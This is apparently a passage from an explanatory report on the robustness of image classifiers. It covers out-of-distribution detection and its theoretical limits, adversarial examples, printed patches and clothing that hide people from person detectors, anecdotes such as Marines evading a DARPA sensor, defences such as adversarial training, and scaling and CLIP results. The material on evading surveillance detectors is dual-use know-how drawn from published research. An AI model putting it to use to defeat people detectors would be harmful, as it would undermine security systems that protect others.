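Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes lacks the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence and energy scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, and distance scores measure how unusual a picture's features are. None of these scores measures what matters, which is whether the picture came from a different source than the training pictures.

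Experiments on ImageNet networks show that confidence can mislead for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Pictures of several known objects are familiar but produce low confidence because more than one label fits. Detectors based on the raw scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were also as confident about unfamiliar striped textures as about ordinary pictures. Across 14 networks, the raw-score detectors had an average FPR95 above 60%.

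Li and colleagues then measured how much better use of the features could reduce the error. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones for training. This classifier still could not fully separate the two groups, and its error is a lower limit for any method that uses the same features. For the largest network they tested, that error was above 5% on a difficult collection.

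A second source of error was larger for some networks. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average, but the combinations that helped with one collection made detection worse on others. Lee and Kang's fitted detectors similarly learned directions that did not carry over.

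One common proposal is to use several networks, or a probability distribution over one network's weights, and flag pictures on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about the weights, which disappears as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of people and empty rooms, all the networks would agree, even about a coat on a stand, so the method would not flag it.

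Another approach is to model the familiar pictures directly and flag the improbable ones. However, a more accurate model can be a worse detector, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred correctly on 0 flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar values very poorly, but it ranks values by how far to the right they lie, which gives an AUROC of 92%. The accurate model does worse because it contains no information about where the unfamiliar values are.

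The argument is strong against any promise to catch everything unfamiliar, but detectors are still useful. An FPR95 of 17% on NINCO means that the detector flags about five out of six unfamiliar pictures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also suggests that the features often contain more information than the scores extract. It tested networks that compare a picture with a list of written names. The best network's FPR95 was 6.0% when the list included the correct names for the unfamiliar objects, and 51.3% when a language model instead guessed 20 close relatives of each known class. The network could distinguish most of the unfamiliar objects once it had their names, but nobody can supply those names in advance.

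### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that detecting unfamiliar pictures is not learnable without restrictions on the range of unfamiliar pictures that might appear. They call detection learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the best achievable error rate as it trains on more familiar pictures, whichever unfamiliar pictures from an agreed range turn up later.

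Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect partly because some of them look like familiar ones, as posters of people resemble photographs of real people. Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, familiar pictures of this kind make up 18% of all inputs and unfamiliar ones make up 5%, so the best rule accepts them. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, the shares are 10% and 25%, and the best rule rejects them. A method trained only on familiar pictures cannot determine which case applies.

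Fang and colleagues' second impossibility theorem shows that, under conditions many methods meet, detection is not learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar pictures never overlap. For one standard type of network, they showed that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures 96 pixels on a side has more than 66,000 digits, so a guarantee that depends on an unlimited supply of training pictures has little practical value. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere, although detection is learnable where unfamiliar pictures differ clearly in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), an extended version of this work, adapts the theory to commonly used measures.

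Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of training pictures needed can vary from case to case. Under this weaker definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures still isn't enough to make detection learnable, but a gap of more than some fixed distance τ between them is.

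Their method accepts a picture only if no permitted arrangement could make it unfamiliar. With a gap of τ, it is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts pictures within τ of a training picture. It never accepts an unfamiliar picture as long as the gap exists, but it rejects every familiar picture farther than τ from its examples. A sensor trained without pictures of legs would therefore reject the woman at her desk until somebody added such pictures to its training set. The guarantee doesn't apply to the poster, because the necessary gap doesn't exist in that case.

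### The legs, the coat and the poster

Suppose the engineers add the simplest detector to the toy scorer and decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 0.75.

| Picture | Confidence | Result | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full body | 0.96 | "person" | "person" |
| Bare room | 0.88 | "no person" | "no person" |
| Head and shoulders, 14 cells | 0.70 | "unknown" | "person" |
| Legs under a desk | 0.73 | "unknown" | "person" |
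| Coat on a stand | 0.70 | "unknown" | "no person" or "unknown" |
| Poster | 0.96 | "person" | "no person" |

The detector corrects the classifier's error on the coat. It declines to answer for the legs, which the classifier had missed, and for an ordinary picture that the classifier had got right. It does not change the result for the poster. A threshold of 0.72 would still flag the coat, but the legs would again be classified as "no person". If the evidence from the coat were slightly stronger, neither threshold would flag it.

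A distance-based detector could separate the coat from the real head and shoulders if the network had learned suitable features. It might not help with the legs, which may well be farther from the training photographs than the coat. The detector would probably classify the poster as familiar.

Engineers design and train classifiers to give the same answer when the lighting, position or visible part of a person changes. A detector that flags these changes, including a view of only the legs, works against that aim. Li and colleagues advise deciding in advance whether a system should cope with a given change or report it. In one version of the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, unusual pictures of known objects count as familiar, so a detector scores lower if it flags them. Zhang and colleagues found this version a serious challenge for every method they tried.

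The engineers would also have to set the threshold using pictures taken where the classifier will be used, as in face recognition. A threshold that accepts 95% of the well-lit photographs in their collection could reject far more than 5% of pictures from a dim room.

### After the sensor answers "unknown"

Garov and Chaudhuri describe declining to classify an unfamiliar input as the simplest response to it. In the office, the heating still has to be on or off. If the system treats "unknown" as occupied, the woman stays warm and the coat keeps the heating on in an empty room, as it did before the detector was added. If the system treats "unknown" as empty, the coat no longer wastes energy, but the woman sits in the cold. The detector alone can't improve one result without worsening the other.

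Whether a classifier should decline to answer depends on how the penalty for declining compares with the penalty for an error. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for declining. If p is the probability that a person is present, answering "no person" has an expected penalty of 4p, and answering "person" has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The answer with the lowest expected penalty is "no person" if p is below 0.125, "person" if it is above 0.5, and "unknown" in between. The toy classifier would decline on the legs, at p = 0.27, but would still report the coat as a person, at p = 0.70. If the penalty for declining were above 0.8, declining would never be the best choice. These thresholds assume that p is a true probability, which is least likely for unfamiliar pictures.

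A fallback is more useful if it gathers new information. The system could take another picture, wait for movement or check a heat sensor, which would distinguish the woman from the coat in most conditions. Waiting does little harm when the system controls heating, because a room cools slowly. A car has less time, and its safe fallback depends on what it is doing. Koopman advised that a robotaxi that has just hit something should stay stopped.

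Requiring several flags in a row would remove some needless flags, such as those caused by a person walking past at an odd angle. It would not remove those caused by someone who sits in the same unusual position all morning, because that person, like the coat, would be flagged in picture after picture.

At the error rates in the worked example, a reviewer would need 94 minutes a week to check the 565 flags from one sensor at ten seconds each. A building with 50 sensors would need about 78 hours. A reviewer who finds that seven flags in eight are needless may also stop looking carefully. Checking a small sample would be more practical, and the engineers could add those pictures to the next training set, with legs labelled "person" and coats labelled "no person". Staff would first have to agree to let people look at pictures taken in their offices.

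## Images and objects made to cause errors

The office sensor's errors with the poster, the coat and the woman at her desk were accidents. People can also cause errors deliberately, in different ways. An ordinary poster of a man would mislead almost any person classifier because it looks like a man. A burglar can try to avoid detection by crawling behind the desks, without knowing how the sensor works. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can use a computer to search for a pattern that makes it misclassify a picture people would still recognize correctly.

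In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This definition covers the burglar and the pattern but not the poster. It also covers the projected pedestrian that made a Tesla slow down, which required no search because an ordinary picture was enough.

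### How tiny changes add up

Most research has defined an adversarial example more narrowly, as a picture that the classifier gets right, altered by a small worst-case change. Let x be the original picture, stored as numbers between 0 and 1, and let each number change by at most ε. The adversarial example is x + δ, where δ is the permitted change that raises the classifier's loss the most. A common limit is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Changes this small are hard to see.

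A linear score shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results:

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

The worst change for a picture of a person lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

A colour picture 96 pixels on a side has 27,648 numbers. If every weight is 0.01 in size, changing one number by 4/255 moves the score by only 0.00016, but changing all of them by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 4.34. A full body with a score of 3.10, as in the toy scorer, would drop to −1.24, and the probability of "person" would fall from 0.96 to 0.22. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because the increases and decreases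 nearly cancel. The worst case is larger by a factor of √27,648, or about 166.

ReLU networks are linear within each region of their input space, though not overall, so similar sums apply to small changes. A network can therefore handle ordinary camera noise and still fail on a change nobody would notice.

### Printed patterns against person detectors

Changing a picture's pixel values requires access to the file. A printed pattern only has to be in front of the camera, but it must keep working as the distance, angle and lighting change. Early researchers doubted that this was possible. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested two standard object detectors on altered stop signs that had misled another group's road-sign classifier. The detectors found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. The researchers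 suggested that the original test had cropped each picture closely around the sign, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle. They saw no evidence that any printed pattern could fool a detector across a wide range of views.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) presented a patch about 40 centimetres square that hid people from the detector YOLOv2. When they added patches digitally to pictures of pedestrians, the detector still found 87.1% of the people with a patch of random noise, but 26.5% with the most effective optimised patch. They also showed a printed patch working on video but did not measure its success rate. The printed patch worked best when the person held it in the right place, and the patches did not work well against detectors of a very different design.

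In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues tested printed and digital patterns. Their digital tests separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the body. They scored detectors by average precision, which combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds. A plain grey patch lowered YOLOv2's score for people from 63.6% to 48.0%, and an optimised pattern lowered it to 10.7%. Covering alone could therefore account for about three-tenths of the larger drop.

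The patterns were less effective when printed. Sweatshirts made to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer about half the time and worked poorly against other detectors. The most effective digital pattern also did poorly as a poster held upside down, which suggests it exploited something particular the detector had learned. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference between digital and printed results to the camera, which breaks the pattern into pixels and compresses the picture.

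These experiments tested detectors. A simple classifier like the office sensor's may be easier to fool because a pattern has to change only one score. A detector considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes, and the pattern has to suppress every box that contains the person. However, the sensor's 96-pixel camera would record a 40-centimetre patch four metres away as a square about eight pixels wide, which would erase most of the detail. Neither study tested a classifier or a camera with such low resolution, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

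### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests partly confirm the early doubts about distance and angle. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed 30 patterns and photographed them at up to nine metres. The patterns lost much of their effect with distance, as average precision for detecting people rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on. Brighter light weakened the patterns.

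Newer patterns may work more reliably. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for 24-centimetre patches at various distances and angles. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a camera in a moving car approached a person with a sheet of A4 paper. The detector identified the person with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but missed the person when the paper carried the pattern. Both results come from the researchers who designed the patterns, and the moving-car test was a simple demonstration.

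Zheng and colleagues also compared nine defences that try to find a patch and remove it, or reduce its influence, before the detector runs. Averaged over 11 detectors, average precision against digital patches was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, the best defence. But an attacker who knows about a defence can often design a pattern to get past it. PAD, one of the defences that held up best against such attackers, sometimes wrongly identified people in real photographs as patches, and the detector then missed them.

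Patterns that cover more of the body are harder to defend against. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed one shirt and one pair of trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. An undefended detector missed the wearer in 96.1% of the pictures. With each of nine defences, it missed the wearer in more than 64.8%. Several of those defences had worked against small patches. In a separate digital test, one of them gave no advantage when the patch was one and a half times as wide.

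### Marines, a cardboard box and a fir tree

People can also avoid detection without a printed pattern. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a system for detecting people who approach a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the sensor without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

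The news site took this second-hand account from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. The account includes no false alarm rate and no description of what the other three Marines did. Scharre also told the site that the result did not reflect what such systems could do by 2023. The story is therefore weak evidence about any current product, but it shows how people behave when they want to get past a sensor.

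Most of what the Marines did resembles the failure with the legs. The somersaulting Marines were in a pose that did not appear in the six days of walking, and the tree left only part of a person in view. The box is different because it may have hidden its occupants completely. A single picture of a box gives no reason to answer "person", but a guard would be suspicious of a box moving across a field.

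Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over the sign or knock it down instead of designing a subtle pattern for it. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, but found no compelling example. An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. A defence that causes more errors on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

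Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this reasoning. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Small worst-case changes cause errors with all three properties. The choice of defence should then depend on how often attackers are likely to be present.

### Bird or bicycle

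*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers were not limited to making small changes to an image. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and weights, and could submit any image, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explicitly allows new photographs, computer graphics and edited pictures. A single confident mistake would defeat a classifier, and the first to go 90 days without one would win half the prize money. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures.

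These rules would allow a case like the legs under the desk, such as a bird with only its feet in view, if all the judges recognised it, but they would exclude a case like the coat, because every picture must show a bird or a bicycle.

The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 entry that scored 100% on every warm-up test. The page describes the main contest as still in preparation and gives no results for it. In a later contest, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), entrants made large, visible changes to pictures, and people scored the results.

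### Training on the worst case

The best-known defence against small pixel changes is adversarial training, which trains a network on altered pictures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the subject, describes the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who wrote it as a min-max problem:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

θ stands for the network's weights, and ε limits every number in δ. For each of the N training pictures, the inner part finds the permitted change with the largest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In the linear example with ε = 4/255, the worst change raises the full body's loss from 0.04 to 1.49. Training can reduce this higher loss by shrinking the many small weights whose effects add up in the attack.

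A network that learns to ignore faint patterns loses some accuracy, because those patterns can be useful. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the attack's wrong answers, and it still did well on normal pictures. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

The table compares the most robust networks on three benchmarks with the best ordinary networks. The robust network's CIFAR-10 figures come from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and the rest come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

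| Benchmark | Limit ε | Robust network, under attack | Robust network, normal pictures | Best ordinary network, normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Differences in network design explain part of the gap in normal accuracy. For designs that Bunzel could compare with and without the defence, normal accuracy was lower with it by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest network in the comparison is from 2024.

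Reported accuracy under attack can also be too high, because programs search for the worst change and may not find it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a re-test of more than 50 defended networks with a standard set of four attacks, which also found that many published figures were too high. On RobustBench, a stronger attack has since lowered one leading CIFAR-10 score from 75.3% to 73.1%.

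We can use these figures to roughly answer Goodfellow's question about how often attackers must be present. If an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust network on CIFAR-10 is 5.8 points less accurate on normal pictures and 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it is more accurate overall only if at least 7.3% of pictures are attacks. On ImageNet, the share is 16.4%. Few people would attack a heating sensor, so its builders would probably lose accuracy on normal pictures and gain little in return.

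### Guarantees against patches

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that no patch within stated limits can change an answer. Suppose each cell's evidence in the toy scorer depends only on the pixels inside it and always lies between 0 and 1. A patch that touches k cells can then reduce the total evidence by at most k. A full body has 25 units of evidence and needs ten to be detected, so no patch touching 15 cells or fewer can hide it. In ordinary networks, each cell draws on a wider area, so one patch can affect many cells and the guarantee is weaker.

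ObjectSeeker, one of the two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, draws lines across the picture and runs the detector repeatedly, each time hiding everything on one side of a line. If a patch lies entirely on one side of any of these lines, at least one version of the picture hides it completely. The patch cannot prevent detection if the detector can find the person in that version. The defence therefore relies on recognising partial views, which the office sensor does badly.

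The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the size and number of patches, and checking every possible position becomes much slower with more patches. In a test with one patch per picture, ObjectSeeker raised the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 32.2% to 69.2%. NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87.4%. The attack in that test was not designed to get past either defence, so the results may overstate NutNet's advantage.

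A certificate guarantees only that a patch can't change the answer, and the answer may already be wrong. In the toy scorer, a life-size poster fills 25 cells and gets the same certificate as a live person.

### Legs, posters and coats

Adversarial training covers only pictures whose pixel values each differ from those of a training photograph by a few brightness steps, such as eight. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel usually counts as a large change by this measure, though people barely notice it. Replacing a woman's upper body with a desk, so that only her legs show, is far outside the covered range because it changes thousands of pixel values, many by far more than eight steps.

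Adversarial training could make a classifier worse at telling a person from a poster. Suppose a picture of a man and a picture of a poster of him differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both, so adversarial training would require the classifier to answer both "person" and "no person" for it, which is impossible. With ε = 8/255, this conflict arises when the two pictures differ by at most 16 brightness steps in every pixel value, which could include differences caused by faint print texture or a slight glare.

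Adversarial training seems more likely to help somewhat with the coat. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments in which changes designed to mislead adversarially trained networks also altered what people saw, so these networks seem to rely on features closer to those that people use. Such a network might give less weight to the fine texture of cloth, but it could still count the coat's roughly human outline as evidence of a person.

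Most tests with other kinds of change show that the protection is narrow. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Madry's group had trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits. They altered only the background and left the digits easy to read, but the network got none of the altered pictures right. In the warm-up to the bird-or-bicycle contest, one small network trained by Madry's method scored 19.6% on small pixel changes, compared with 0% for an undefended version, but both scored 0% on shifted and rotated pictures.

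Zhang and colleagues ran the test closest to an office camera, using a person detector trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. Its average precision on people in clothes with random patterns was 93.7%, compared with 88.5% for an undefended detector. When the researchers optimised the clothing against each detector, the trained detector's score fell to 6.0% and the undefended detector's to 0.03%. *PBCAT* (2025) extends adversarial training, which usually covers only small pixel changes, to printed patterns on people.

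The bird-or-bicycle results also show that a network can handle common corruptions of a picture but fail on small worst-case changes. An ordinary network with no defence scored 99.2% on the first and 1.6% on the second. Two defended entries scored 100% on both, and did slightly better than the ordinary network on shifted and rotated pictures. Their designers knew which attacks the warm-up would use, so these scores don't show how the networks would handle unannounced changes.

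## Whether broader data and larger models remove the failures

The office sensor's classifier is small, and its engineers trained it on a narrow set of photographs. An obvious remedy is a larger network trained on more varied pictures. Better data and labels helped the small networks in Wake Vision's tests, and a large transformer came close to human accuracy on partly hidden objects. But a network that does better on unusual images may be better on all images, so researchers need a way to separate gains specific to unusual images from general gains in accuracy.

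### Accuracy above the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks that name objects. They plotted each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs against its accuracy on a shifted test set, one that differs from the training photographs. They then fitted a trend line, β, to the networks that had no special training for robustness. The effective robustness of a network f is its height above that line:

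ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the familiar images and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted ones. The trend is nearly a straight line when each accuracy a is converted to log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)).

Suppose the log-odds of a person classifier's accuracy are usually 1.79 lower on partial views than on full bodies. A classifier with 90% accuracy on full bodies should then score 60% on partial views, and one with 95% should score 76%. If the first actually scores 70% and the second 80%, their effective robustness is ten and four points, respectively. The second classifier is still the better choice for the office, since it makes fewer errors on both kinds of picture.

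Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a method is applied to the same network. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained networks were 6.7 points above the trend on average. But adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames.

Only more diverse training data helped with several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, the best network lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. It had been trained with 300 million extra images, but another network trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond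 what accuracy on the original test set predicts. Thousands more close, full-body photographs might therefore improve the office classifier in general without making it unusually good at recognizing legs.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. For ImageNetV2, the trend line had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on it. Changing the model size, training length or number of training images moved models along the line but not off it.

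Two of their weaker results resemble the office case more closely. On pictures from wildlife cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. These cameras differ in angle, lighting and background, as office cameras do. The other task was to decide whether a tissue image contained a tumour. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. A company that picked its person classifier by accuracy on familiar photographs could see a similar drop in a new office.

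### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

ObjectNet consists of photographs of objects in unusual positions, places and views. Among the networks Taori and colleagues tested, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ObjectNet well, with an R² of 0.95.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. The researchers discarded a photograph if either of two networks recognised the object in any of ten crops, or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. They then selected clear pictures by hand. They kept 80 of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs they started with. DenseNet-121, which they had not used for the selection, scored about 2%, while the researchers estimate that people score about 90%. Classifiers identified the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames.

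Newer networks improved quickly on ImageNet-A. Once a network was more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues conclude that a test built from pictures that fool one network won't necessarily stay hard for later ones.

By 2025, the best networks scored far higher on both collections. *DINOv3* (2025) compares networks by leaving each one unchanged and training only a final layer on ImageNet.

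| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 74.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are 1.1 points apart on ImageNet but 12.6 points apart on ObjectNet. Accuracy on familiar photographs therefore predicts ObjectNet accuracy much less reliably among networks with different broad training than it did among the networks of 2020.

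Without the extra training on ImageNet, the largest network in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimate for people. On ObjectNet, it scored 88.2% on the 113 categories that overlap with ImageNet's, which is the usual test, and 79.0% on all 313 categories. Its training included heavy random cropping and a step that rewarded the network for producing the same features when part of a picture was hidden. Both should help with partial views such as the woman's legs, although neither benchmark measures that directly.

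More data has not removed every shortcut. *Stranger Things* (2026) measures how much worse networks do on objects in unusual surroundings than in typical ones. When only a final layer was trained for the task, the gap grew with the amount of pretraining data, from 19.3 points for the original DINO to 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. Pasting objects into other scenes while training the final layer reduced DINOv3's gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points. Engineers who adapt a large network for an office sensor would still need to choose their own training pictures carefully.

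### Whether CLIP had already seen the test

CLIP learned from pictures on the web and their captions. It turns each picture and each text into a list of features, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To classify a picture, engineers write a description of each class. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the picture's features by those of each description, adds up the results and uses the totals as the raw scores for softmax. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP models used this way are far more robust than networks trained on ImageNet when pictures differ from those in ImageNet. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned to recognise objects in general or whether their training pictures already included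 the sketches, paintings and odd views in the tests.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP without the web images most similar to the test pictures. They started with about 200 million web images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet, then removed every web image that was more similar than that, so the remaining collection was no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet was.

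Close copies of the test pictures explain little of CLIP's advantage. Removing the 8.3 million images most similar to those in a test made of sketches lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Similar removals lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7% on ObjectNet and from 23.3% to 23.0% on ImageNet-A.

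But the retrained CLIP had still seen many sketches. Its training data might have lost a sketch of a dog that resembled one in the test but kept sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the earlier experiment's remaining images, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs and used it to build a collection of 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained on this collection did noticeably worse on renditions. The researchers conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image.

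The two experiments are compatible, because CLIP can recognise a sketch of an object without having been trained on sketches of that object, but does much better if its training data included sketches of other things. Neither experiment tested whether the same holds for partial views. If it does, a classifier could learn to recognise legs under a desk without any pictures of that exact scene, as long as its training set included people cut off or hidden in many other ways.

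Other studies also attribute CLIP's robustness to the variety of its data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of training images as the cause. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that CLIP models trained only on ImageNet pictures with captions are not robust, so learning from text is not enough on its own.

Part of the apparent advantage may come from how researchers measure it. When they use a trend line based on ImageNet, they treat ImageNet as familiar to every model, although CLIP was trained on different pictures. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that accuracy on several familiar test sets usually predicts a model's accuracy on shifted images better than accuracy on one does. Researchers have also started to make harder tests,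 such as *LAION-C* (2025), an out-of-distribution benchmark for models trained on web-scale data.

Robustness to different renditions can be a disadvantage when a classifier is shown a poster of a person. In ImageNet-R, a standard test of renditions, the right answer for a painting of a dog is "dog", and the largest Perception Encoder scored 96.5%. A network that recognises painted and photographed people equally well will report more posters as people if its only task is to decide whether the picture shows a person.

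### Asking whether the person is really there

The engineers could ask a more exact question. With CLIP, they could compare each picture with descriptions such as "a person at a desk", "an empty office with a poster of a man" and "an empty office with a coat on a stand". They could also ask a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words, whether a living person is in the room, and tell it to ignore posters and screens. They could use the same model to search a photo library by changing the question, so they would not need to relabel the training set for each use.

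A better question doesn't add information to the picture, so a larger model has to recognize a poster from the same few clues as a small one. CLIP still uses softmax, so it can confidently mislabel an object that fits none of the engineers' descriptions.

Current models answer most simple questions about pictures correctly, but not every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and giving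 the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in at least one of four tries. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a random sample of easy questions.

The five best models all scored 100% on a looser measure that allowed four attempts at each group, so most of their errors were lapses on tasks they could do. An office system could reduce such lapses by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, the majority of three would be right 97% of the time. But errors on the same poster are unlikely to be independent.

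Other benchmarks find larger weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, reports consistent failures. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine scattered visual cues into a whole, as people do when they recognise a colleague through a mesh screen. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of its questions. No model had a median score above 8.2% across the 12 task types, although the best model beat people on one type, by 88.2% to 71.4%.

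*AdaLoop* (2026) compares models on 24 visual tasks, including matching shapes, counting points and completing jigsaws. Each task has a standard and an out-of-distribution version.

| Model | Standard version | Out-of-distribution version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |

These models scored high on the first set of pictures but lower on the second. They had not been trained on the tasks, so the second set may be harder rather than less like the data they learned from.

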